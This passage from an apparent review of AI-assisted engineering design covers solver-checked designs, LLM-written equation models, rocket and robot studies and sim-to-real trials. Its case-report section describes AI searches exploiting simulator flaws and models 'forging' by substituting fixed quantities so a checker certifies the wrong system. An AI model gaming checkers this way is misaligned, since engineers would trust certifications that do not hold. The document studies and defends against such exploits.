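| SmolLM3-3B | 0.2% | 28.7% | 44.6% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 0.6% | 26.3% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 21.8% | 39.5% |

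Much larger commercial models did worse when Cui and colleagues gave them the tasks without examples or a solver. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements on 15.5% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5 on 7.3%, which shows that a capable recent model can still fail most such tasks when nothing corrects it. The comparison does not show that the small models are better at engineering, because they had been trained on thousands of similar tasks.

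The reward has to put feasibility first. When Cui and colleagues instead combined all the criteria into a single score, Qwen2.5-3B produced valid solids more often (98.4%, up from 90.1% before this stage), but its share of fully feasible designs fell from 21.8% to 18.8%. With a combined score, a model can offset a violated limit by improving on an easier criterion.

The training also covered a narrow domain. Every part was made of the same structural steel, with one end fixed and a force of 100 kN on the other. The test tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks, so the results don't show how the models would handle aluminium, vibration or a bolted joint.

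An engineer who uses a trained model without a solver also gets an unchecked design. Even with the best model in the table, about four designs in ten break a requirement, and the output doesn't show which ones. The engineer still has to run the solver, though the design may need fewer rounds of revision.

### A language model that writes the equations

Wilhelm and colleagues could not verify any of GPT-5.5's 30 direct robot designs as feasible. They propose that the language model instead write an explicit engineering model, which is a list of equations, constraints and objectives, and that an optimiser choose the parts.

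First, a retrieval program gives the language model a list of the properties in the parts catalogues, with their units and how often each is filled in. The language model uses these properties to write the equations. An engineer then reads the equations, corrects mistakes and adds measured values or missing effects. Finally, a conventional optimiser searches the catalogues for combinations of parts that satisfy every constraint. The quadcopter problem alone has more than 77 billion combinations. The optimiser returns the designs with the best trade-offs between cost, speed and payload, meaning that any permitted design that is better than one of them on one measure is worse on another.

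One of the quadcopter equations gives the power needed to hover as (mg)^(3/2) / (η√(2ρA)), where m is the total mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, ρ is the density of air, A is the area swept by the propellers and η is an efficiency, set to 0.55. For a 1 kg quadcopter with four propellers 127 mm across, this is about 158 W. The model adds 5 W for other equipment and treats 80% of the battery's energy as usable. A 30 Wh battery then lasts 8.8 minutes, short of the required 10 minutes. If all the energy were usable, the battery would last 11 minutes and the design would pass.

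The verdict depends on that 80%. An engineer can find the figure in the list, test a battery and replace the figure with the measured value. If a language model had simply recommended the battery, the same assumption might have influenced the choice without being stated anywhere.

The optimiser's guarantee applies only to the equations it receives, and early versions of those equations can be misleading. For the line-following robot, Wilhelm and colleagues checked the best designs from the fifth version of the model against the final version. Of 43 designs, 19 broke at least one constraint. The other 24 were feasible, but the final model's designs offered better trade-offs than any of them. Nothing in the optimiser's output had indicated that the model needed the intervening revisions, which added drag at the robot's rear contact point, used more cautious constants and drew on earlier observations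 of physical robots.

The method can also hide a gap in the data. Wilhelm and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to favour properties that catalogues usually list, because the optimiser cannot evaluate a part when a property it needs is missing. This makes the problem solvable, but the language model could leave out an important constraint because few suppliers publish the data for it. An engineer reading the equations would have to notice the omission.

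### Rocketry and the sources of specialist knowledge

Rocket design is a specialised field with good simulators, so it shows how much knowledge the tools can contribute. In *LLMs for Engineering*, Simonds (2025) connected language models to RocketPy, which simulates rocket flights. RocketPy supplied the equations for drag, mass loss as fuel burns, and parachute descent. Simonds added a stress calculation, a list of materials and prices, and manufacturers' data on commercial motors. Simple rules rejected impossible layouts, such as a motor wider than the rocket body. The language models had to choose from the lists and set the dimensions.

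In the first task, the rocket had to reach an altitude of 3,048 m. Half of the 100 points depended on altitude, and the rest on cost, landing speed, sideways drift and whether the rocket stayed intact. One person with several years of experience in university rocket competitions scored 76.6 within five attempts. Claude 3.7, the best of the language models, started well but levelled off at 75.7 after 30 rounds of feedback.

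Simonds then trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on the simulator's scores, and its best design reached 80.0. The gap between feedback and training was wider on a harder task, landing close to a chosen point, where the best language model with feedback scored 71.8, the person 91.6 and the trained model 95.6. These language models are now old, and one person with ten attempts is a limited benchmark for human ability. Simonds reports the trained model's results only for these two tasks, so they don't show that it learned to design rockets in general.

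The scores are also more precise than the simulator. In documented flights, RocketPy predicted the peak altitude to within 2%, or 61 m in the altitude task. In the second task, the trained model's rocket landed within 12 m of a target 5.65 km away in simulation. If the simulator's error in landing distance were also 2%, it would be about 113 m, so a real rocket could miss by much more than 12 m. The scoring also has the weakness Cui and colleagues found in combined scores, because a rocket that broke up in flight lost only 10 points in the altitude task.

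*RocketAgent* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2026) addressed a longer problem, the preliminary design of the thrust chamber for a small liquid-fuelled rocket engine. A single agent planned the work and ran a series of specialised programs. The table lists what each source contributed.

| Source | Knowledge supplied |
|---|---|
| Knowledge graph, a database of linked facts | Earlier designs, suitable methods and known conflicts, such as high performance against adequate cooling |
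| RocketCEA | The theoretical performance of the propellants |
| RPA | The size of the chamber, heat flow and wall temperatures |
| A surrogate trained on flow simulations | Quick estimates of the injectors' spray angle and pressure loss |
| DeepFlame and Fluent | Detailed simulations of the spray, combustion and flow |
| Abaqus | Temperatures and stresses in the injector plate |
| Engineers | Requirements, limits and approval of major changes |

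The agent first chose the propellant mixture with the best theoretical performance and searched for a cooling system that suited it. None of the 74 candidates met all the limits. The engineers had approved a change of mixture in advance in case this happened, and 8 of 70 candidates with the new mixture met the limits. He and colleagues point out that the failed search did not prove cooling impossible with the first mixture. The search covered a limited range of designs, so the correct verdict was "undecided".

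The agent also corrected a mistake that a solver could not detect. A stress calculation had passed, but the agent noticed that the temperatures were paired with the wrong cooling design, so it fixed the pairing and reran the calculation. A solver's result applies only to the inputs it receives, and in a long project those inputs can easily become outdated. In a separate test, He and colleagues submitted an old geometry file to the Abaqus stage. The system blocked the file when its revision checks were on and accepted it when they were off.

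The surrogate's average error for spray angle was 3.7° on ordinary test cases but 5.9° on 140 designs that an optimiser had selected. Only 81% of the true angles were within two standard deviations of its predictions, compared with the roughly 95% expected if its stated uncertainties had been accurate. Its errors for pressure loss did not increase in this way. He and colleagues used detailed flow simulations to check the two injector layouts they were considering, rather than relying on the surrogate alone.

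Whether a layout passed depended on limits set by engineers. The layout with five injectors failed because its flow was too uneven, with a variation of 5.08% and a worst deviation of 6.5%, both above the 5% limit. The layout with four injectors passed, although its simulated thrust was 472 N instead of the required 500 N, because the limits allowed a 10% difference in thrust. He and colleagues state that the simulations do not establish whether the engine would ignite reliably, burn stably or survive repeated use. Those questions require material tests and firings.

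### Whose knowledge the simulator contains

One possible objection is that a simulator only shifts the problem of missing domain knowledge to whoever wrote the simulator. The rocket studies support this objection. The language models could design rockets because other people had worked out the aerodynamics, measured the motors and listed the materials. In a field without such tools, somebody would have to supply this knowledge first.

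Even defining a pass involves engineering judgement. Berger and colleagues use the highest stress anywhere in the part, which can include false peaks at rigid supports like those in Wilke's bracket analysis. Cui and colleagues ignore the most highly stressed 1% of the part's volume, which avoids many false peaks but could also exclude a very small region where a real crack can start.

*CAD-bench* acknowledges that its scoring programs encode engineering assumptions and might penalise a valid alternative design. For some tasks, it reduces the score if a shape differs greatly from a reference solution. This is most likely to penalise unusual designs, which include every design in a field without precedents.

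Wilhelm and colleagues reply that people can inspect explicit equations and constants. An engineer can question the 80% battery figure, measure the true value and rerun the optimiser. It is harder to find and correct a single assumption among the billions of parameters in a language model. Known equations also hold for new designs.

Inspection has limits, however. Users of commercial programs such as Fluent and Abaqus can check the settings and material data but not the source code. A missing equation is also harder to notice than a wrong number. For example, a reader of the fifth version of the robot model would have had to realise that it left out drag at the rear contact point. If a language model writes the equations and proposes the designs, the same gap in its knowledge can affect both, so the check is no longer independent.

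The reply is therefore convincing where engineers know the governing equations and can measure the constants. They can then use a simulator to reduce what they don't know to a list of specific values to test. The reply is much weaker where nobody knows how the machine is likely to fail, because the simulator may lack the relevant equation. A program that searches thousands of designs may then find one that passes only because the simulator omits that equation.

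## Case reports: designs that pass the checker and break the physics

An exploit is a design that scores well because of an error or omission in the checker. A program that searches many designs keeps the highest-scoring one, whatever the reason for its score. It can therefore find flaws in a simulator, just as the optimizer's curse favours designs whose performance a surrogate overestimates. Most of the evidence comes from case reports, in which someone noticed something wrong with a winning design and traced the cause. These reports show how exploits arise but not how common they are, because nobody reports the ones that go unnoticed.

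### Solar panels that floated in mid-air

At 7 a.m. on the longest day of the year in Boston, the sun is about 20° above the horizon, and a flat rooftop panel catches about a third of the light it would catch if it faced the sun. In 2012, Bernardi and colleagues proposed three-dimensional structures that catch more light in the morning and evening. One was an open cube with solar cells on its floor and four walls.

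In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) used two of Google's AI systems to look for better shapes. Antigravity, a coding agent, first reproduced the 2012 results with the original program, and the researchers corrected several small errors in the program's optics. The second system, ERA, then ran the search. Its language model writes a short program that builds a structure out of triangular panels, a simulator scores the structure, and the model modifies the program to raise the score.

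The simulator divides each panel into small cells. At six-minute intervals through June 21, it traces a line from each cell towards the sun and checks whether another panel blocks it. It then computes how much light the cells absorb, including light reflected once from other panels, and adds up the energy over the day.

The first search found structures that scored about four times as high as a flat panel. Some of their panels floated in mid-air, which let light pass underneath. The simulator computed only optics, so it did not check whether the panels were supported.

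Antigravity identified the problem and proposed a connectivity test. The test starts from the triangles that touch the ground, moves to every triangle that shares a corner with one of them, and continues until it can reach no more. If any triangles remain unreached, they are floating and the design receives a heavy penalty. A large panel attached at a single corner would still pass, even if a strong wind would tear it off.

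ERA then got high scores from stacks of overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimetre across. The gaps between them were so small that the simulator, with its limited numerical precision, missed panels that blocked the light. In the simulation, light passed through solid panels, and several panels in a stack could collect the same sunlight. Brenner and colleagues added a penalty for overlaps but don't explain how they calculate it. They also enforced the limits of the permitted space, because some designs had avoided shade by extending beyond it.

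A human expert directed the search and examined the results together with Antigravity, so the case doesn't show that an AI system can find a simulator's flaws without human help.

The remaining gain was modest. The best design with the same panel area as the cube collected 2.9% more energy than the cube over the day. It had an opening to the south and a dividing wall down the middle. Another design collected 89% of the cube's energy with 40% less panel area. When the researchers allowed four times the cube's panel area, the best result was slightly worse than the 2.9% design, because closely packed panels shade each other.

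Brenner and colleagues scored these final designs only in the patched simulator. It models only direct sunlight on a single day, and it ignores the electrical losses that occur when brightly lit and shaded cells share a circuit. Any of these simplifications could introduce an error larger than the 2.9% difference.

### Earlier exploits and what newer cases add

Exploits are much older than language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases from evolutionary algorithms, which vary designs at random and keep the best. In the 1990s, Karl Sims used one to evolve simulated creatures made of blocks. Some swimmers reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts very quickly.

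Sims's simulator used Euler's method, which treats speed and force as constant during each short time step. A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring should keep the same energy, but Euler's method multiplies that energy by 1 + (2π/N)² at every step, where N is the number of steps per bounce. With 100 steps per bounce, the weight's energy grows by 48% per bounce. If the weight bounces five times as fast, each bounce gets only 20 steps, and the energy grows more than sixfold. Fast twitching gave the swimmers unphysical energy in a similar way.

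In a later project, Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. A robot's design therefore affected how accurately it was simulated. The search produced robots with so few cells, and such long time steps, that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed these cells out with a strong upward force, and the robots used the pushes to vibrate their way across the ground. The researchers raised the minimum size, increased the damping on contact and changed the rule for the time step.

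Fixing one flaw does not guarantee that the next result is sound. Another team used a program to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched their energy model to prevent this, but the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 cases of surprising behaviour from many kinds of machine learning to this record, 16 of them newly documented. It finds that language models have not solved the problem, although they have learned a great deal about how the world works. The floating solar panels fit this finding, since any current language model can explain why a panel needs a support.

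A more capable program can also find exploits that weaker ones missed. In the game NetHack, an agent was supposed to reach a character deep in a dungeon. Instead, it ate something that caused hallucinations, and the game's scoring program gave it credit when a nearby monster took on that character's appearance. Earlier algorithms had not found this loophole. So an engineer shouldn't assume that a simulator is safe with a new model just because it caused no trouble with an older one.

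Some omissions are obvious only to specialists. In one experiment, a learned controller kept the plasma in a fusion reactor stable by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose. This strained the machine so much that the physicists asked the controller's developers not to do it again. The developers removed those coils from the controller's options and retrained it.

### Certificates for the wrong system

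A checker can also calculate correctly and still approve the wrong design. Vyas and Stoev studied this problem with PHACT, their loop for proposing and revising designs. Physics code certifies a design if it meets every constraint. The verdict is "impossible" if several different attempts fail for the same physical reason, and "unknown" if the code's equations don't cover the goal.

Vyas and Stoev wrote ten feasible and five impossible goals in each of five fields: drone aerodynamics, DNA chemistry, gravitational-wave astronomy, electronic filters and drug particles. With PHACT, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced valid designs for 88% of the feasible goals, up from 52% without it. It missed the other six because two runs timed out, three stalled without a verdict, and one ended with a wrong verdict of "impossible". As in the search for a rocket engine cooling system, repeated failure did not prove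 that the goal was impossible.

On the 25 impossible goals, the model working alone produced seven designs that the physics code accepted when Vyas and Stoev checked them afterwards. Five were in astronomy, where Vyas and Stoev studied the cause in more detail.

In one astronomy goal, the model has to verify that two black holes, with masses fixed at 36 and 29 times the sun's, have a chirp mass of 50. Chirp mass is a combination of the two masses that astronomers measure from gravitational waves, and its true value here is 28.1. An ordinary checker tests only whether the masses and chirp mass submitted by the model agree. The model can therefore submit different masses, such as 57.4 each, which do have a chirp mass of 50. The checker's calculation is correct, but it certifies a different pair of black holes. Vyas and Stoev call this forging. The same could happen with the shelf bracket if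 a model had to confirm that a bracket 2.5 mm thick was strong enough but gave the solver one 7 mm thick.

To fix this, the checker should read the fixed quantities from the goal itself and derive the result. It then computes 28.1 from the original masses, and the model cannot submit others. The table shows how often each kind of checker certified an impossible goal.

| Test | Checker accepts the model's figures | Checker derives the result |
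|---|---|---|
| Astronomy, model always chooses its likeliest output | 10 of 15 | Not tested |
| Astronomy, more random output | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Astronomy, deliberate fault in the checking software | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All five fields, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| All five fields, Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

The 80 trials without a forgery mainly test the software, because the checker's design already prevents this kind of substitution. That protection requires a complete list of the fixed quantities. If the brief fixes the positions of the bracket's screws but the list omits them, the model can still move the screws.

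Allowing the model to answer "impossible" was less effective. Without the physics code, this reduced acceptable-looking designs for impossible goals from seven to two, but the model also refused four feasible goals.

Vyas and Stoev wrote both the goals and the physics code, and they work for the company that funded the study, so an independent set of goals would be a stronger test. Deriving the result also doesn't help when the code lacks a relevant equation. If PHACT's code had contained only optics, it could have certified the floating solar panels, because the panels did not require the model to change any fixed quantity.

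### Recognising an exploit without a reference design

An existing design gives an engineer an idea of what score is plausible. The open cube collects 2.2 times as much energy as a flat panel, so a score of four was a reason to look more closely. A floating panel is also easy to recognize as wrong. With a new kind of machine, an engineer may not know what score to expect, and a strange appearance is weak evidence against a design that is supposed to be new.

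Strange results are also sometimes correct. Dharna and colleagues describe how the physicist Mario Krenn had a program search for optical experiments that entangle photons, linking the properties of these particles of light. He gave it two crystals that could each produce a pair of photons with three possible colours, so he expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 linked states, but the program found an experiment with ten.

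After discussing the experiment with his supervisor for several days, Krenn concluded that it was valid. He had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair. In the program's arrangement, either crystal could produce all the photons, and the uncertainty about which crystal had produced them provided another way to link them. If Krenn had patched the simulator to reject anything above nine, he would have removed a correct result and missed the discovery.

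### How well the defences work

Comparing a score with a physical limit doesn't require a reference design. For example, a structure cannot collect more sunlight than enters the space it occupies. A low sun shines on the sides of a cube as well as its top. By the formula Brenner and colleagues use for the strength of sunlight, about 2.2 times as much light enters a cube on June 21 as falls on its base. A flat panel reflects about 16% of the light that hits it, so even a structure that absorbed all the light entering the cube would collect at most 2.6 times as much as the panel.

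A score of four is therefore impossible for any structure inside the cube, whether or not its panels float. The missing supports can't account for the whole score, so the simulator probably also counted some light twice or allowed panels outside the cube. The limit also helps explain why the final gain was modest, from 2.2 for the original cube to 2.3 for the best design.

*NeutronGym* (Ding and Do, 2026) builds a similar limit into a checker for AI-designed neutron instruments, which direct a beam of neutrons onto a sample. Mirrors and apertures can't make the beam brighter than its source, and this limits how many neutrons a detector can receive. In one type of instrument, good designs reached 93% to 99% of the limit, so even a small exploit would probably exceed it. But one legitimate design appeared to reach 114%. The simulator follows randomly generated neutrons, and only 250 had reached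 the detector. With ten times as many neutrons, the figure fell to 99%.

The limit was much less useful for an instrument that measures neutrons scattered by a sample. When both apertures were fully open, some of the direct beam leaked around the plate meant to block it, and the detector counted the leaked neutrons as signal. One such design scored 11,992 times its target. The leaked neutrons had also passed through the apertures, so a limit on how many the apertures admit could not rule them out. Ding and Do instead added a geometric check for the leak.

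Refining the resolution exposes errors that depend on step size. With 1,000 steps per bounce instead of 100, the weight on the spring gains 4% in energy per bounce instead of 48%. A swimmer that relied on this error would slow down at the finer resolution, while a physically valid design would barely change speed. The engineer has to set the resolution independently of the design, as the soft robots showed.

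Some errors persist on a finer mesh. Topology optimisation can produce checkerboards, patches in which solid and empty squares alternate. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) explains that simple finite elements make these patterns seem stiffer than they are. In *HoneyTop90* (2022), a beam designed with four-sided elements had checkerboards on meshes of 90 by 30 and 180 by 60 elements. With hexagonal elements, neither mesh produced them. Neighbouring hexagons always share an edge, whereas squares can touch only at a corner. With simple elements, refining the mesh can remove checkerboards only if the engineer also suitably restricts the pattern of material.

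The hexagonal elements show why a second solver that works differently from the first is useful. A different ray tracer might have detected the shadows that the solar simulator missed, but it would still have accepted the floating panels because it would also compute only optics. Rejecting them requires a program that includes gravity and supports.

Small changes to the inputs can reveal exploits that depend on a numerical coincidence. If an engineer moved each solar panel by a few millimetres at random, many of the tiny gaps would widen and shadows should reappear, while a sound structure 20 m across would hardly change. Another simple test is to rerun a simulation with new random numbers. Ding and Do did this with the best of 30 designs from a noisy simulation and found that the design missed its target.

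An engineer can test for forging by changing a quantity that the task fixes. If the goal gave masses of 40 and 29 instead of 36 and 29, a checker that never reads the goal would still pass the model's substitute pair. But small changes don't expose every exploit. A floating panel still floats after it moves by a millimetre, and the neutron beam still leaks. A sound design that depends on precise values, such as a sharply tuned filter, can also fail this kind of test.

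Engineers can also attack the checker before they use it. Ding and Do did this by submitting designs produced without any reasoning about the problem. In early versions of two tasks, one fixed design passed about half of the test problems. After they repaired one of these tasks, a rule that copied two limits from the problem statement passed 96%, so they rejected that version for training. They found nine flaws in total, but such attacks can expose only the weaknesses that somebody thinks to test for.

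Building a design avoids the simulator's errors, but the measurement can still be flawed. Dharna and colleagues recount that in 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a real circuit board as an oscillator, which should produce a steady signal by itself. They left out capacitors, which normally set the frequency. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, and those signals had looked steady during the two milliseconds of each test.

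## Physical trials: AI designs built and tested

A simulation predicts whether a design will work, and building the design tests that prediction. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents that write programs for robots, laboratories and industrial controllers. It finds that researchers rarely measure whether programs that pass in simulation also work on real machines, partly because physical tests are expensive.

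Engineers call the difference between simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap. Li and colleagues use the term for any difference in behaviour. *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that a design fails when built (Y = 0) given that it passed in simulation (V = 1), written Pr[Y = 0 | V = 1]. If ten designs pass in simulation and four of them fail when built, the gap is 40%.

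### Fifteen simulated passes and no real ones

In RoboBuilder, four AI agents (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) designed small robots from a box of about 3,000 plastic bricks, beams, gears, wheels and motors. Each robot had to cross one of ten obstacles, such as a ramp, a gap, a rope or a wall, and each obstacle had three levels of difficulty. The agents also wrote each robot's motor program, a timed list of commands. The robots had no sensors, so they could not correct errors on the way.

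An agent had 30 simulations to find a design that passed. If it failed, it got 30 more and could add a 3D-printed part that it designed itself. A design passed if the simulated robot reached the goal in time and stayed upright there for five seconds in each of three runs: one with the planned start, one with the start shifted by 1 mm and one with the start delayed by 50 milliseconds.

Before this benchmark began, Nehme and colleagues tried a simulator that used public data and estimates for friction, joint strength and motor power. Fifteen robots passed in simulation. They built all fifteen and ran them 44 times on the real courses, but none got across. Tyres slipped, long frames sagged, joints pulled apart and gears lifted away from each other.

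Even with fifteen failures, the true gap could be below 100%. If 18% of such designs could cross, fifteen in a row would still fail about one time in twenty. But a gap much below 80% would be hard to reconcile with the result.

### Bench tests and videos

Nehme and colleagues then had Opus 5.5 improve the simulator. Opus first requested measurements of the parts, which the researchers made with simple equipment. They hung bricks from a motor held on by four studs, and the motor came off at 515 g, or 1.26 N per stud. They also tilted a course board until a brick slid at 23°, which gives a friction coefficient of 0.42 (the tangent of the angle).

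The largest reported correction concerned friction pins, which join two beams and resist turning. The simulator had assumed that a pin resists up to 24.5 N·mm of torque, but the measured value was about 4.5 N·mm. At 50 mm from the pin, this reduces the weight it can hold up from 50 g to 9 g, so an arm that stayed up in the simulator could drop on the real robot. Theory cannot supply a constant like this, but a few hanging beams were enough to measure it.

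Opus 5.5 also learned from videos of the real runs. It compared each video with the simulation at matching times, adjusted the simulator's constants and wrote code for effects that the simulator lacked. In one run, the battery box fell off on a steep ramp, so the agent made simulated joints release when overloaded. In another, the motor whined but the wheels never turned, so it made loosely fitted gears slip in the simulation. The researchers had set some runs aside for validation, and the agent kept a change only if the revised simulator reproduced the outcomes of the training runs and remained accurate on the validation runs.

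The new simulator correctly predicted 35 of 38 runs, including nine of the ten validation runs. The validation score is probably optimistic, because those runs had been used to decide which changes to keep. The videos also leave some constants uncertain. A car that climbs a ramp too slowly may have slippery tyres or a weak motor, and it may not be possible to tell which from one fixed camera without force sensors. Nehme and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might fit the videos equally well.

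### How many of the later designs worked

Robots designed after the simulator was finished test it better, because nobody had used them to fit it. Each agent attempted all 30 combinations of obstacle and level once. The researchers built every design that passed and gave each one up to three tries. A design succeeded if it crossed at least once.

| Level | Tasks attempted | Passed in simulation | Crossed the real course | Share of simulated passes that crossed |
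|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 40 | 39 | 30 | 77% |
| 2 | 40 | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| 3 (hardest) | 40 | 19 | 8 | 42% |
| All | 120 | 86 | 57 | 66% |

The overall gap was 34%, widening from 23% at the easiest level to 58% at the hardest. Harder levels have bigger obstacles and tighter time limits, which probably make them less tolerant of the simulator's errors. The figure for the hardest level is rough because only 19 robots were tested. If the designs were independent, the true share of designs that could cross at that level could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 64%.

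The share of simulated passes that succeed in physical trials also differs from the chance that an agent will solve a task. At the hardest level, the agents found a simulated pass for 19 of 40 tasks. Eight of those 19 robots (42%) crossed in reality, so the agents solved 20% of the tasks.

The change from none of 15 to 57 of 86 is too large to be luck, but the two groups contain different designs, so the better simulator may not explain all of it. Among robots that crossed the course in both simulation and reality, those that were faster in simulation were usually faster in reality too (rank correlation 0.78, where 1 would mean an identical order).

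Most of the failed robots stalled at a step or wall, fell off, tipped over or ended up hanging under the rope. The causes included uneven assembly, gears fitted too tightly, flexing frames and parts that worked loose. A better constant would not prevent all of these failures, because the simulator models a perfectly assembled robot and a person has to assemble the real one.

### Redesign after a filmed failure

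At the two easier levels, 18 of the 67 passes in simulation were failures on the real course. Nehme and colleagues returned each failure to the agent that had designed the robot, with videos of the real attempts and the matching simulation. The agent had to record where the two diverged, which part was involved, and whether the fault lay in the design, the simulator or the assembly.

The agent could then make a small correction to its own copy of the simulator. An automatic check accepted the correction only if the old robot now failed in simulation as it had in the video. Next, the agent designed a new robot, which had to pass the usual test and at least three of five more simulations with random changes to properties such as motor strength. The researchers built the robots that passed.

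In one case, Opus 5.5 designed a robot with spoked wheels to cross a row of round bumps. The robot crossed them in simulation, but its wheels spun against a ridge on the real course. After watching the video of the run, the agent lowered the friction coefficient in the simulation between hard plastic and the bumps from 0.39 to 0.30, and the simulated robot got stuck too. The agent then designed a robot with "whegs", wheels whose spokes work like legs, driven through a worm gear, and this robot crossed the real course.

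One round of redesign reduced the 18 failures to five, so the share of designs passing in simulation that led to a working robot rose from 73% to 93%. For one of the five, no redesign passed in simulation. The other four were redesigned but failed again when built.

The 93% figure measures recovery from a known failure, because each agent saw video of its robot failing on a particular course and the researchers tested the new robot on the same course. An engineer with a new design for a new course has no such video, so the first-attempt figure of 73% is the better guide, though it applies only to similar robots and obstacles. The simulator corrections may not carry over either, because each agent fitted its correction to a single failure and nobody checked it against the other filmed runs. Testing whether the corrections carry over would require putting them into one simulator and using it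 to design robots for courses none of the agents had seen.

It is also unclear how much the videos helped. Across the two levels, the researchers built 18 redesigns, including one for a robot they had left out of the pass rates, and 14 (78%) crossed. That is close to the 73% for first designs, although one robot had already failed on each of these courses. Some of the gain may therefore come simply from having a second try. A comparison group of agents that redesigned their robots without the videos would help to settle this.

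The researchers built 135 robots for the whole project, including 26 to improve the simulator and 18 redesigns. Nehme and colleagues estimate that building, repairing and testing them took 240 hours. The agents ran 16,427 simulations in the benchmark, so even in a study devoted to physical testing, the researchers could build only a small fraction of what the agents simulated.

### Designs that nobody could build

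RoboBuilder's agents could use only the parts in the box, and a program rejected designs whose parts overlapped or did not connect. Without such rules, some designs that pass in simulation cannot be built. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Bridging Language and Physics* with continuum robots, which bend along their whole length like an elephant's trunk. In their robots, motors pull tendons that run along a chain of small segments.

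OpenAI's GPT-5 designed robots for 14 tasks, such as grasping an object, crawling through a tunnel and opening a drawer. A simulator reported physical faults, and the language model corrected them. After this step, 96.2% of the designs were plausible robots that ran in simulation without failing. Each robot then learned to control its movements by trial and error in the simulator, and about 27% succeeded at their task.

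Chen and colleagues chose three successful designs, 3D-printed and assembled them, and tested them on the same tasks as in simulation. One was a single tapering arm that curled into a spiral to catch a moving object, another was a three-fingered gripper, and the third had six twisting fingers that closed around small objects. All three worked, and they moved much as they had in simulation.

These successes don't show how large the gap is. Chen and colleagues compared the movements by eye and reported neither the number of tries nor any failures. They also picked designs that had performed well, for tasks where the robot's large base had room for motors. Even if they had picked the three designs at random, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

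Chen and colleagues explain why they could not build some of the other successful designs. In the simulator, a tendon can pass straight through the robot's body to a distant attachment point, whereas a real cord must go around it. Simulated motors can also deliver far more force than any real motor of a suitable size and weight. A study that measures the gap between simulation and reality using only built robots leaves these designs out, although an engineer would regard them as failures. A simple rule that tendons cannot pass through solid parts would catch the first fault before printing.

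### Rockets that flew well and landed badly

In *Rocketsmith*, Pak, Barkley and colleagues (2026) report failures in more detail. Their system connects a language model to a CAD program, the flight simulator OpenRocket and software that estimates the weight of 3D-printed parts. Three of the researchers used it to design four rockets between 0.8 and 1.15 m long. They printed them in plastic, fitted commercial motors and launched the rockets on 3 May 2026.

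| Rocket | Predicted peak altitude | Measured peak altitude | Landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Power 1 | 339 m | 276 m | Body broke apart when the parachute opened |
| High Power 2 | 334 m | No altimeter | Parachute did not come out, and the rocket hit the ground at high speed |
| High Power 3 | 474 m | No altimeter | Landed intact in a tree |
| High Power 4 | 570 m | 479 m | Landed intact in a field |

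All four rockets flew straight. The system had checked for this with a standard calculation of whether the centre of gravity is far enough ahead of the point where air pressure effectively acts. Both failures happened during recovery, when a small charge should push the rocket apart near the top of its flight and release the parachute.

On High Power 1, the charge fired about 14 seconds after launch instead of the expected 10. By then the rocket was falling fast, and the sudden pull of the parachute broke the body. Pak and colleagues attribute this to an imprecise adjustment of the motor's delay, which is set by drilling. But the plastic body had cracked during manufacture, and the team had filled the cracks with epoxy. One flight is not enough to tell whether an uncracked body would have survived.

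On High Power 2, the charge probably fired, but the sections did not separate. It was the only one of the four rockets with sections held together by shear pins, small pins that should break when the charge fires. The pins are a plausible cause, but Pak and colleagues do not establish why the sections stayed together.

The two rockets reached 81% and 84% of their predicted altitudes, according to their altimeters. Their top speeds were 17% and 20% below the predictions, so the error had already appeared by the time they were moving fastest. This suggests low thrust, extra weight or extra drag during the climb, though two flights are too few to identify which. The errors are much larger than the 2% that Simonds quotes for RocketPy, the simulator in his altitude task. The two studies used different simulators and rockets, but a rocket that fell 16% short of Simonds's 3,048 m target would miss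 it by almost 500 m.

People designed one motor holder and the electronics covers for these rockets, prepared the printing instructions and repaired the cracks. A safety officer inspected every rocket before launch, and the team made the changes the officer suggested. High Power 4 had the best flight and also the most human involvement. The trial therefore tested engineers working with an AI system, and the results don't show how the system's designs would have flown without human help.

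### Engines with no reported failures

LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, designs rocket engines with a program called Noyron, which applies physical rules and manufacturing limits that engineers have written into it. Its first engine was 3D-printed in a copper alloy, with very thin cooling channels. TCT Magazine reported from the test site that, with eight hours left to fire the engine, some people were confident cleaning had removed the loose metal powder left by the printer, but others worried it might still be blocking the channels. A cooling calculation would not have revealed a blockage, because it would assume clear channels.

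The company later built an aerospike, an engine in which the exhaust flows around a central spike instead of through a bell-shaped nozzle. Fabbaloo's *Computational Engineering Breakthrough* reports four successful firings and no failures. This is good evidence that a computer-generated design can work, but it rests largely on the company's account. Four successes, even if independent, are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%. All four firings also used the same engine, so they are weak evidence about the next design.

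In March 2026, LEAP 71 and a Chinese printer manufacturer exhibited a much larger aerospike, one metre tall. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and HBD produce 200 kN 3D printed aerospike rocket engine* reports that the companies printed it in one piece on the first attempt, which shows that the shape can be manufactured. The engine is designed to produce 200 kN of thrust, but the article reports no firing, which would be needed to test that figure.

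### A laboratory whose own check was disputed

It is easy to see whether a robot has crossed a gap, but other trials need an instrument and a program to interpret its readings, and the interpretation can be wrong. The best-known dispute over such an interpretation concerns the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California that makes inorganic powders.

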